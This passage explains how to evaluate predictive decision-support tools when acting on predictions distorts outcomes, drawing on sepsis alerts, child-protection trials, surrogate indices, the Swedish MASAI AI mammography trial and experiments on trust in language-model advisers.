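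Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) show the same effect on measured accuracy in a preprint, *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*. They took a published model based on hospital records and simulated doctors treating more of the patients it flagged. The model's AUC fell as treatment became more frequent and more effective, even though its predictions stayed the same. In another simulation, raising the treatment rate by 16 percentage points made measured precision about 65% too low. A hospital that interpreted such a fall as a fault in the model might retrain or abandon a model that was helping its patients.

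### Advice that helps to cause what it predicts

Acting on a prediction can also make it look better than it was. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives a hypothetical example about radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so a medical centre decides to reserve it for the patients expected to live longest. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so they no longer receive radiotherapy. But these tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre is withholding it from the patients who would benefit most.

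In an invented example, when everyone received radiotherapy, 60 of 100 patients with slow-growing tumours survived six months, as did 40 of 100 with fast-growing tumours. Under the new policy, the first group still has 60 survivors, but the second has only 20. The model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71, although 20 more patients die within six months.

A reliance score would reward doctors for following the model's advice. A doctor who follows it and withholds radiotherapy from 100 patients with fast-growing tumours sees 80 of them die, as predicted, and appears to have been right 80% of the time. A colleague who overrides the model and treats 100 similar patients sees 40 survive, twice as many as among the first doctor's patients, but appears to have been right only 40% of the time.

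A hospital therefore can't tell from a rise or fall in AUC alone whether a model is helping. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out what such a change means in a simple setting with two kinds of patient, where the hospital used to treat either everyone or nobody and now treats only one kind.

| Whom the hospital now treats | Whom it treated before | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Nobody | Harm | Benefit |
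| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | Nobody | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy example belongs in the last row, so its higher AUC is a sign of harm. They also show that a model in this setting is useless for treatment decisions if it is well calibrated both before and after the hospital adopts it. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 40% of the patients it gives a 40% risk go on to have the outcome. If that figure is still 40% after doctors start acting on the score, their actions have made no difference to those patients.

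Real hospitals have a mix of these situations, and doctors don't always follow the model. But the radiotherapy policy is plausible, because doctors use prognostic scores for small-cell lung cancer, such as the Manchester score, to avoid over-treating patients who are likely to do badly.

### Sepsis alerts and the doctors they advise

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, causes or contributes to about a third of hospital deaths in the United States. Early antibiotics and fluids can save lives, so many hospitals use software that predicts which patients will develop sepsis. One of the most common programs comes from Epic Systems, which makes software for electronic health records.

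*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested the first version of Epic's model on 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 3,766 of them with sepsis. The researchers recorded when each patient met the formal criteria for sepsis and when clinicians first ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. These orders suggest that somebody already suspected sepsis, and in 85% of the sepsis cases at least one came before the patient met the criteria. The model's accuracy depended heavily on which predictions they counted.

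| Predictions counted | AUC | Share of sepsis cases flagged | Share of flagged stays with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before clinicians' first order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUC of 0.47 is no better than guessing. Kamran and colleagues think the fall happened partly because the model used clinicians' orders, including antibiotics, to make its predictions. A doctor who suspected sepsis and ordered antibiotics would raise the patient's score, and the model would then appear to have predicted the sepsis. This cause differs from the one in the example of 100 treated patients, where treatment prevented the outcome.

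The model also had less data early in a stay. To separate the two explanations, the researchers built a simple comparison model that ignored clinicians' orders. Its AUC fell too, but only from 0.60 to 0.51. Early prediction therefore seems hard in general, and the AUC of Epic's model probably fell further because the model relied on orders from the clinicians it was meant to advise.

This also makes reliance harder to measure. If a doctor orders antibiotics at noon and an alert appears at one o'clock, the records show an alert and a treated patient. An evaluator who doesn't check the times might conclude that the alert persuaded the doctor.

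Epic released a second version in 2022 that performs much better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. Its AUC was 0.82 to 0.92. Counting only predictions made before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, it was only slightly lower, at 0.80 to 0.90. When the model identified a case before clinicians did, it was typically 1.4 to 7.1 hours ahead, depending on the site. It still produced many false alarms. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients developed sepsis.

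But the alerts were live during the study, so they may have affected which patients were counted as having sepsis. The researchers counted a patient only if the patient had signs of organ failure and clinicians had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. If an alert prompted a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics for a patient whose organs were failing for some other reason, the patient would meet the definition and the alert would look correct. Early treatment could also prevent organ failure, which would make a correct alert look like a false alarm.

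Wong and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians' responses to the alerts may have inflated the model's accuracy. They point out that the share of patients with sepsis stayed close to its historical level at all four sites, and that every site already used alerts from the first version. This is reassuring, although the share could also stay the same if extra diagnoses and prevented cases cancelled out. Running both versions without showing clinicians the alerts would have avoided the problem, but the hospitals depended on them for patient care.

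The headline figures also use each patient's highest score before sepsis began. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026), a preprint on 31,951 hospital stays, reports an AUC of 0.86 for the second version when scored that way, but 0.62 when every prediction is counted separately. The lower figure may be more relevant to a doctor deciding whether to act on the current score.

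### Estimating what would have happened without action

An evaluator can try to score predictions against Y(0) even for cases in which someone acted. Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019) call this counterfactual evaluation in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, because Y(0) in those cases is what would have happened under a decision that nobody took.

The simplest approach is to look only at untreated cases, but these may differ from the rest. Coston and colleagues instead use a "doubly robust" estimate, which combines two models. One predicts each patient's risk without treatment, and the other predicts each patient's chance of receiving treatment. For patient *i*, let *s* be the predicted untreated risk and *p* the chance of treatment:

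Estimated untreated outcome = *s* + [(1 − D) ÷ (1 − *p*)] × (Y − *s*)

For a treated patient, the second term is zero, so the estimate is the prediction. For an untreated patient, the formula adds the prediction's error, scaled up to represent similar patients who were treated.

Suppose 100 patients look alike in the records, and doctors treat 80 of them. The risk model predicts that 30% would deteriorate untreated, which is 6 of the 20 untreated patients, but 8 do. Each untreated patient represents five patients, so the 2 extra cases add 10 to the 30 predicted for the whole group, which gives a corrected risk of 40%. If the model had predicted 40%, its errors would have cancelled out and the correction would have been zero, even if *p* was wrong. The method is called doubly robust because the average is right if either the risk model or *p* is right.

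The evaluator can then calculate precision and other measures from these estimates, provided that three assumptions hold:

- **Consistency.** The recorded outcome is the one that belongs to the decision actually taken, and treating one patient doesn't affect another. This could fail if one patient takes the last intensive-care bed.
- **Exchangeability.** This is the selection-on-observables assumption again: nothing outside the records influenced both the decision and the untreated outcome. If a nurse gets a patient treated because the patient looks grey, and nobody writes that down, the untreated patients will be healthier than they appear on paper.
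- **Positivity.** Every kind of patient has some chance of going untreated. If doctors always treat a certain kind, the records hold no untreated patients to learn from.

#### Testing the method on hotline calls

Coston and colleagues applied the method to more than 30,000 calls to Allegheny County's child-protection hotline. They trained one model in the usual way, to predict whether someone would report the child again within six months, and a second to predict whether this would happen if the county did not investigate. The first model performed better in a standard evaluation against the recorded outcomes, but the second performed better in a counterfactual evaluation. From the counterfactual evaluation, they also found that the first model underestimated risk for children whose cases the county had investigated, because some investigations had helped.

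Nobody knows the untreated outcomes for all these children, so the researchers looked for other evidence. Of the children later placed in foster care, the usual model would have screened out nearly half at the county's existing investigation rate, while the second model would have flagged 73% for investigation. In simulated data, where both potential outcomes were known, standard evaluation again rated the worse model higher, and the doubly robust estimates were closest to the true values.

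The choice of evaluation also affected conclusions about race. The county was more likely to investigate reports about Black children, and investigation lowered the risk of another report. The second model therefore seemed to overestimate the risk to Black children when judged by the recorded outcomes, but it was well calibrated for both Black and white children in the counterfactual evaluation.

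Exchangeability is the most doubtful assumption here. Coston and colleagues defend it because the data capture most of what call screeners use, including the screeners' own ratings of risk and danger. But the screeners also relied on details of the allegation that the data left out. The method also rules out placement as a proxy, because the county can observe placement only after an investigation and so cannot use it to measure a child's risk without an investigation. The researchers had to use repeat reports instead, a proxy that county leaders distrusted.

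#### When everyone who is flagged gets treated

In the example of 100 flagged patients, doctors treated them all, so positivity fails and the doubly robust method has no untreated patients to use. For such cases, Ansari and colleagues propose a correction that takes the effect of treatment from other data, such as records from before the alerts. If treatment lowers the risk of deterioration by 20 percentage points and the alerts led to 100 extra treatments, those treatments prevented 20 deteriorations. Adding these to the 20 recorded deteriorations brings precision back to 40%.

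The correction worked well in simulations. But it needs an accurate estimate of the treatment's effect, and estimating that effect from ordinary records requires the same untestable assumption of exchangeability. It also handles only one prediction per patient, so it can't be used for sepsis models that update every few minutes.

### Randomising access to the advice

An organisation can avoid many of these assumptions by randomly choosing which cases come with advice, as in the Dane County bail trial. Comparing later outcomes between the two groups then shows whether access to the advice helped. Such trials are still unusual in hospitals. The review *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* notes that many studies of alerts compare outcomes before and after a hospital introduces them, so the effects of other changes can be mistaken for the effect of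 the alerts. It also reports that many AI early-warning systems have not reduced deaths. Ansari and colleagues add that withholding advice becomes harder to justify once it is part of standard care.

In *Better Together?*, the economists Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills describe a trial of this kind that they ran in a large Colorado county, covering 4,681 children. Child-protection workers there meet in teams of about five to decide which reports to investigate. From November 2020 to March 2022, the trial randomly assigned households to two groups, and teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for the children in only one of them. Like Allegheny's score, it predicted removal from home within two years. It drew mainly on the family's past contact with child protection and did not use the new allegation. Households that were reported again stayed in the same group, so the trial compared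 lasting access to the score with none.

#### What happened to the children

Grimon and Mills measured harm using hospital records from across the state, starting 30 days after each child entered the trial. Child-protection workers don't decide who goes to hospital with an injury, so this outcome depends less on the agency's decisions than foster care does. Children in the group without the score averaged 0.17 injury-related hospital visits. The average was 21% lower in the group with the score, although a difference that large could have arisen by chance (p = 0.068).

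An index combining six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046), and all six components fell. However, the researchers had specified the components in advance but not how to combine them, and one alternative, a simple count of visits, gave a weaker result (p = 0.10). Little can be concluded about removals from home because the trial was too small. The evidence that access reduced harm is encouraging but not conclusive.

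#### How the workers used the score

Teams wrote down the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it. But they did not carry out more investigations overall and were no more likely to investigate children with high scores. Comparing scores with decisions would therefore have shown almost no reliance. In the Dane County trial, by contrast, access to the score brought bail decisions closer to its recommendations but did not significantly reduce errors.

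The teams seemed to choose different children when they had the score. Among children they decided not to investigate, later harm was somewhat lower in the group with the score, which suggests that the teams left out fewer children in danger. Among those they did investigate, caseworkers found existing injuries in about 11% of cases with the score and 6% without it. The teams also mentioned family structure and changes over time more often in their notes when the score was available. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score summarised a family's history quickly and left the team more time to consider what was new in the current report.

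A high score also doesn't always justify another investigation. In the year before the report, the county had already investigated 30% of the children with the highest score. Such a child may be at high risk, Y(0), but another investigation may do little to change that. The decision depends on the difference between Y(0) and Y(1), which the score did not estimate. A team that declined to investigate a child with a score of 20 may have accepted that the risk was high and correctly judged that an investigation would do little to reduce it.

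The trial can't show that the number itself helped, because seeing any score may have reminded teams to think about the family's history. But the researchers found effects that varied with the score, which suggests that the number mattered. For example, access to the score seemed to reduce investigations of Black children with low scores. Without access, teams investigated these children far more often than other low-scoring children. This result is uncertain because the trial included only 170 Black children.

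#### Why the trial cannot grade an override

Suppose a team sees a score of 18, decides not to investigate, and the child later goes to hospital with a broken arm. The trial doesn't show whether an investigation would have prevented the injury. Comparing all such children with those the teams did investigate wouldn't show this either, because the teams chose whom to investigate. Nor would data from the group without access to scores, because its teams had no score to override.

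To learn whether overrides are right on average, the county would have to randomise the final decision whenever the team and a rule based on the score disagreed. Grimon and Mills could not include a group in which the algorithm alone decided, for legal and practical reasons. They instead estimated how the algorithm would have performed alone, and concluded that teams with the score probably did better. That conclusion depends on further assumptions about children whom the teams and the algorithm would have treated differently.

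Randomising the final decision would also show only the average effect. If investigating 100 disputed cases prevented ten injuries, overriding the advice in those cases would have been a mistake on the whole, but nobody could tell which ten children the investigations had protected. The team's decision not to investigate might have been correct for the other children.

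## When the outcome arrives years later

The county would never learn which ten children the investigations had protected, however long it waited. Other outcomes do become known, but only after a delay. A lender that makes a five-year loan will know in five years whether the borrower repaid it, but will never know whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid.

A late outcome can also go unrecorded, for example because a patient moves abroad or a family leaves the county. Evaluators therefore often work with incomplete follow-up, in which some outcomes are known, some will be known later and some never will be.

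Delay causes three problems. The outcomes that arrive first may differ from those that arrive later. By the time the later ones arrive, the developer may have replaced the tool, or its users may have changed how they use it. A result that takes years also usually follows many decisions, so it is hard to know which to credit or blame.

### Early defaults and late defaults

Suppose a lender makes 1,000 loans, of which 100 will eventually default, 30 of them in the first year. Loan officers approved 150 of the loans even though an adviser had flagged them as risky. Those 150 include 60 of the 100 loans that will default, but only 6 of the 30 that will default in the first year.

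| | After one year | When every loan has ended |
|---|---|---|
| Defaults on record | 30 | 100 |
| Defaults that the adviser had flagged | 6 (20%) | 60 (60%) |
| Flagged loans that have defaulted | 6 of 150 (4%) | 60 of 150 (40%) |
| Overrides that look correct | 144 of 150 (96%) | 90 of 150 (60%) |

This could happen if early defaults mostly come from fraud or sudden job loss, while the adviser is good at spotting debts that build up slowly. After a year, the adviser seems to miss four defaults in five, and the officers who ignored it seem to have been right nearly every time.

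A larger sample with the same pattern would also give 20% after a year. If the lender knew from older loans that only 30% of defaults come in the first year, it could predict 100 defaults in total, but it still wouldn't know that the adviser had flagged most of the later ones. To learn that, it could run the adviser on applications from five years ago and compare its flags with the defaults that followed, though those borrowers faced a different economy.

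Statisticians call a loan that is still running "censored". Survival analysis, a set of methods for censored data, counts each loan only for as long as the lender has observed it, so a loan that hasn't defaulted yet does not count as repaid. But these methods can't show what happens in the fourth year if no loan has run that long.

### Predicting the late outcome from early ones

An evaluator who can't wait may use a surrogate outcome, an early measure that predicts the later one. Doctors, for example, use blood pressure as a surrogate for strokes. Once the later outcome arrives, researchers can check how well the surrogate predicted it, which they can't do with a proxy for something nobody records.

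Being correlated with the final outcome is not enough to make a surrogate valid. The usual condition comes from the statistician Ross Prentice, who proposed it in 1989. Let A be the treatment, such as access to an adviser, S the early measures, X what was known at the start and Y the final outcome. Then S is a valid surrogate if:

P(Y | S, X, A) = P(Y | S, X)

Once you know S and X, knowing whether someone received the treatment doesn't help you predict Y. Any effect of the treatment on the final outcome must already show in the early measures.

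A single early measure rarely captures everything, so Susan Athey and co-workers proposed combining several into a surrogate index, a prediction of the final outcome based on all of them. Suppose a lender tests an adviser that suggests repayment schedules for loans the lender has already approved. The lender randomly assigns 1,000 borrowers to schedules set with the advice and 1,000 to schedules set without it. After six months, it knows who has missed a payment and whose credit card is near its limit. It also knows from older loans how often borrowers with each combination of these signs defaulted within five years.

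| Position after six months | Five-year default rate in older loans | Borrowers with advice | Borrowers without advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 5% | 760 | 700 |
| Card near its limit only | 15% | 120 | 140 |
| Missed payment only | 20% | 80 | 100 |
| Both problems | 50% | 40 | 60 |
| Predicted defaults | | 92 | 106 |

The index predicts that the advice will prevent 14 defaults per 1,000 loans, four and a half years before the lender could count them.

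*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the three assumptions behind such an estimate. The first is that nothing else differs systematically between the groups, which random assignment ensures. The second is Prentice's condition. The third, comparability, is that the early measures predict default among the new borrowers as they did among the old ones, which a recession could easily change.

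Now suppose the adviser got its good early results by suggesting small instalments at first and much larger ones from the third year. Fewer borrowers miss a payment in the first six months, so the index still predicts 92 defaults. When the instalments rise, many borrowers can't pay and 130 default, so the final outcome is worse even though the surrogate improved. Missed payments did predict default in the older loans, but a clean six-month record is weaker evidence that a borrower will repay when the first instalments were unusually easy to pay.

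Adding more early measures makes Prentice's condition more believable, because the treatment has fewer unmeasured ways to affect the final outcome. But *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that the index can mislead even when the early measures capture every way the treatment affects the outcome. Something unrecorded, such as help from a borrower's parents, may affect both early payments and eventual default. The paper describes how a change to an online service can increase short-term engagement but reduce long-term retention, an example of what statisticians call the surrogate paradox.

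Businesses have tested the method against outcomes that later arrived. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), the index's estimates of a treatment's effect were indistinguishable, after the first month, from estimates based on actual revenue over 18 months. Choosing whom to treat by early revenue alone did not detectably improve on existing practice. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) examined randomised experiments at Netflix and concluded that, under fairly reasonable assumptions, running more and shorter tests was worth the loss of reliability. A company that runs 200 tests can tolerate some wrong results, but a health service deciding whether to change its whole screening programme makes a single decision that may be hard to reverse.

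*Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of how companies estimate long-run effects, reports that practitioners sometimes use "surrogate index" more loosely than theorists do, for any calculation based on short-run results, including one early effect multiplied by a conversion factor.

### Breast screening with AI in Sweden

Breast screening aims to prevent deaths and serious illness, but the first result available is the number of cancers that radiologists find. A later measure is the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that a screening missed and that doctors diagnose before the next one, or within two years if no further screening is due. Interval cancers generally have a worse prognosis than those found at screening.

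A higher cancer detection rate doesn't reliably predict fewer interval cancers. Digital breast tomosynthesis, which takes X-rays from several angles, finds more cancers than ordinary mammography, but studies have not convincingly shown that it reduces interval cancers.

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) measured both. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, a program called Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. Two radiologists read each mammogram that scored 10, and one read each of the rest. Radiologists saw the scores and, for the riskier mammograms, marks on suspicious areas, but they still decided which women to recall for further tests. Pathology reports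 confirmed the cancers, which avoids much of the disagreement among experts who read the same image.

The researchers published the main results in three stages.

| Published | Measure | With AI | Double reading | Comparison (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023, first 80,000 women | Cancers found at screening | 244 | 203 | Ratio 1.2 (1.0–1.5) |
| | Readings by radiologists | 46,345 | 83,231 | 44.3% fewer |
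| February 2025, all women | Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 | Ratio 1.29 (1.09–1.51) |
| | Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 | 44.2% fewer |
| January 2026, all women | Interval cancers | 82 | 93 | Ratio 0.88 (0.65–1.18) |

#### August 2023: a safety check

The first report, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, was mainly a safety check. The programme normally found about five cancers per 1,000 women, and the researchers could have stopped the trial if the rate with AI had fallen to three. The rate with AI was 6.1 (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 6.9).

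At that point, a hospital could conclude that the AI procedure had cut reading by nearly half without a large drop in the number of cancers found. It could not yet conclude that the procedure found more cancers, because the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.052). No one yet knew how many cancers screening had missed in either group.

#### February 2025: more cancers found

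The second report, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), covered all the women and showed that radiologists found more cancers with AI (6.4 per 1,000 women) than without it (5.0). The number of false alarms was almost the same, at 772 with AI and 765 without.

Finding more cancers helps patients only if the extra cancers would have caused harm. Some cancers grow so slowly that a woman would never have noticed them, and finding one, which is called overdiagnosis, exposes her to unnecessary surgery or radiotherapy. Overdiagnosis is a particular worry with in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue. Radiologists found 68 of these with AI and 45 without it.

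Hernström and colleagues point out that AI did not lead to more diagnoses of the lowest-grade form of ductal carcinoma in situ, with three cases in each group. Most of the additional cancers were invasive, meaning they had spread into nearby tissue (270 with AI compared with 217 without). This is reassuring, but 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were grade I, which usually grows most slowly. The number of invasive cancers larger than 20 mm was similar in both groups (44 and 48).

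#### January 2026: interval cancers

More than three years after the last woman joined the trial, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported its primary outcome in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI (95% interval 1.23 to 1.92) and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it (1.42 to 2.15).

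The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI-supported screening if they could rule out an increase in interval cancers of more than 20%, the non-inferiority margin. The upper end of the interval for the ratio was 1.18, just below the limit of 1.20. The researchers had chosen the margin by weighing interval cancers against the saving in radiologists' work. In a group of this size, a 20% increase would have meant about 19 more interval cancers, so the margin reflects a judgment about how much harm would be acceptable in return for 48,000 fewer readings.

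By January 2026, a hospital could conclude that the AI procedure was unlikely to raise the interval-cancer rate by more than 18%, but not that it lowered the rate. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the absolute difference as 0.21 fewer per 1,000 women, with a confidence interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), a Barcelona radiologist, Ignacio Miranda Gómez, calls the 12% reduction "clinically relevant". A true reduction of that size would be clinically relevant, but the trial is also compatible with no reduction. The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers (38 compared with 48), though the researchers present this only as a description.

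The number of cancers found, the early surrogate, rose by 29%, but the later change in interval cancers could easily be due to chance. If a hospital had assumed in 2025 that finding 29% more cancers meant missing 29% fewer, it would have expected about 66 interval cancers in the AI group, rather than the 82 that occurred.

#### What is still unknown about overdiagnosis and deaths

Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion?* that none of the three analyses had overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer as an endpoint. The published counts do show how many cancers the question of overdiagnosis concerns. The women were assigned at random, so the two groups should have had about the same number of cancers, but screen-detected and interval cancers together came to 420 in the AI group and 355 in the double-reading group. Part of the gap of 65 may be chance. The rest must be cancers that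 the double-reading group also had but nobody had yet diagnosed.

If those cancers turn up in the double-reading group at later screenings, AI found them early, and if they never do, AI led to unnecessary treatment. Researchers will never be able to tell which happened to any one woman, because doctors treat nearly every cancer they find. They can eventually tell for the groups as a whole if they keep counting cancers through several more rounds of screening. The comparison will become harder to interpret if women from both groups have AI-supported screening in the meantime.

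The same uncertainty affects the trial's figures for sensitivity, the share of all diagnosed cancers that screening caught. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI (338 of 420) and 73.8% without it (262 of 355), a statistically significant difference. But a harmless cancer found at screening counts as a success. If all 65 extra cancers were harmless, removing them would reduce the AI group's sensitivity to 77% (273 of 355) and roughly halve its advantage.

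In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel views the trial more favourably. The panel thinks the trial suggests a real benefit rather than overdiagnosis, because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Early detection of dangerous cancers would produce that pattern, but so could overdiagnosis, because harmless cancers also tend to be small and confined to the breast.

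The trial may never be able to show whether AI prevents deaths. Suppose that, without AI, 40 women in each group would eventually die of a cancer present at this screening, and that AI prevented four of those deaths in the group that received it. Chance alone would often produce a larger difference than 40 to 36. Researchers would need a much bigger trial, or several trials combined, and would then have to wait many years.

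#### Grading a radiologist who dismissed a warning

Transpara flagged about 1% of mammograms as extra high risk, and the radiologists had instructions to recall those women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Among the first 80,000 women, it flagged 490. Radiologists recalled 189 of these women, 136 of whom had cancer, and did not recall the other 301.

Those 301 overrides all look correct on the day, because no cancer is on record. That judgment is provisional until each woman's next screening, because a cancer found before then could reclassify the override as under-reliance. The radiologist may still have read the image correctly. Lång and colleagues cite reviews in which only 20–30% of interval cancers had shown highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram. The rest were invisible, were too faint to justify a recall, or had not yet begun to grow.

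Researchers can't calculate the two reliance ratios from the trial either, however long its follow-up, because the radiologists never gave a first answer without advice. They looked at each image before turning on the AI's marks, but they could already see its risk score.

### When the tool and its users have moved on

The interval-cancer results concern version 1.7 of Transpara. Version 2.1 became available to clinics in December 2024, about a year before those results came out.

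Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, ran an old and a new version of the model on 117,709 Norwegian screening examinations from 2009 to 2018. Radiologists had found 737 cancers at these screenings, and another 200 had appeared later as interval cancers. The new version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1% with the old version. For interval cancers the share hardly changed, going from 45.0% to 44.5%. Someone who judged the update only by the cancers found at screening would see a clear improvement and miss that, at that threshold, the new version did no better on the cancers that appeared later.

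Two versions can also have similar totals but score individual cases differently. The new version raised 23 of the interval cancers to the top score and lowered 24 others from it. In a programme like the Swedish one, the two versions would therefore send different women to a second radiologist.

The MASAI researchers stored the trial's mammograms so that they can run new versions of the algorithm on them and compare the scores with known outcomes. This will show which women a new version would have flagged, but not how a radiologist would have responded.

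Radiologists' use of the tool may have changed too, even during the trial. Subtracting the first report's figures from the second's suggests that screening the last 26,000 women found roughly 7.2 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 4.6 without it. The ratio is about 1.6, compared with 1.2 among the women in the first report. Chance could explain the rise, and some of the cancers added in the second report may have been in women who joined earlier. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists were getting used to the AI and perhaps trusting it more as they learned what further tests had found in the women they recalled. Lång and colleagues warn that growing trust could eventually become over-reliance. If either is right, the trial's average doesn't describe radiologists who are new to the tool or those who have used it for five years.

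### One result after many decisions

If a woman in the trial dies of breast cancer in 2035, her death will have followed an AI score, one or two readings, perhaps a meeting between radiologists, and years of later screening and treatment. Researchers can still compare whole groups because the first step was randomised, but they can't tell from this which decision in her care was at fault.

Evaluators sometimes assign blame anyway through their scoring rules. Suppose a child-protection hotline receives calls about the same child in months 0, 10 and 20. Each time, the tool gives a high score and the screener dismisses the call. The child enters foster care in month 30. If the evaluator counts placements within two years of a call, the first dismissal is scored as correct and the other two as under-reliance. Yet the first may have been the worst mistake, if help then would have kept the family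 together. The evaluator has also counted one placement as two errors, which makes the evidence against the screeners look stronger than it is.

An evaluator can avoid the double counting by treating the family's whole history as one case. To judge each dismissal separately, the evaluator needs evidence from closer to the time of that dismissal, such as what a caseworker would have found at a visit that week.

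### Scoring forecasts against other forecasts

Some questions won't be settled for so long that no early measure is much use. In 2021 Ezra Karger and co-workers proposed reciprocal scoring for such questions. Two groups of skilled forecasters work separately, and each forecaster's reward depends on how closely their answer matches the other group's median. If you believe the other group is able and trying to get the answer right, your best guess at their median is usually your own best guess at the truth.

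Karger and co-workers found that, on questions that were soon answered, forecasters rewarded this way were about as accurate as those rewarded for being right. That supports using the method on questions about the distant future, but only indirectly, because skill at predicting the next few months may not carry over to the next few decades.

The main objection to reciprocal scoring is that it rewards errors that both groups share. Suppose two panels have read the MASAI reports and estimate the probability that AI-supported screening will cut breast-cancer deaths by at least 5% by 2040. Both medians are 70%, but one forecaster suspects that most of the extra cancers found by screening with AI are harmless, and thinks the probability is 20%. If the penalty is the squared distance from the other panel's median, an honest answer of 20% gets a penalty of (0.7 − 0.2)² = 0.25, and an answer of 70%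 gets none. If deaths do not fall, the usual scoring against the real outcome would reverse the order, giving the sceptic a penalty of 0.04 and everyone who said 70% a penalty of 0.49.

Keeping the groups apart prevents them from copying each other, but it doesn't help if they have all read the same misleading study. The problem is worse if an evaluator uses the method to judge an AI adviser trained on the studies that the forecasters read. The adviser could predict the panels' forecasts closely because it learned the same mistakes. The evaluator can at least keep every forecast, including the sceptic's, and score them all again when the deaths are known.

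## What people learn about an adviser with immediate feedback and with none

An evaluator who lacks the right answer can wait for it, estimate it or keep a score provisional, but the person who receives the advice has to decide right away how far to trust it. Experience can help, mainly when it comes with outcome feedback, meaning that the person learns the correct answer after each case.

Participants in experiments seldom get outcome feedback, even though the researchers usually have an answer key. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined 74 studies comparing people, AI systems and the two together, which Michelle Vaccaro and co-workers had collected for a 2024 meta-analysis. Only ten included a condition with outcome feedback. The typical study was a single session of about 30 cases, with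 no practice and no feedback. Berger and colleagues also cite a survey by Vivian Lai and co-workers, in which 6 of 124 studies of human-AI decision-making offered outcome feedback. The two collections may overlap, so the counts shouldn't be added.

A participant in a typical experiment may therefore know as little about the adviser's record as a call screener in Allegheny. But the experimenter has the answers and can test the effect of feedback by choosing whether to reveal them.

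### Five conversations with an adviser

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which people took advice from a language model. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence. One question was whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than the ball. On average, participants got about half right.

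Participants then discussed five of their answers with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered those questions again. The adviser was a model that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer, whether or not it was right. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer. The table shows how many participants switched to the adviser's answer on that fifth question.

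| Experiment and adviser | Feedback after each question? | Adviser right in all four earlier conversations | Right in two | Right in none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: AI conversation | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: AI conversation | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: AI conversation | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: AI conversation | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3: one-line AI hint | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3: one-line AI hint | No | 19% | – | 16% |
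| 4: AI conversation | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: human conversation | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

The first three experiments had 123, 128 and 420 participants, all undergraduates at one American university. The fourth had 386 adults recruited online, some of whom played the human advisers.

In the first experiment, participants saw the correct answer after each conversation and relied less on an adviser with a bad record. In the second experiment, they never saw the answers, and an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded them as much as one that had been right four times.

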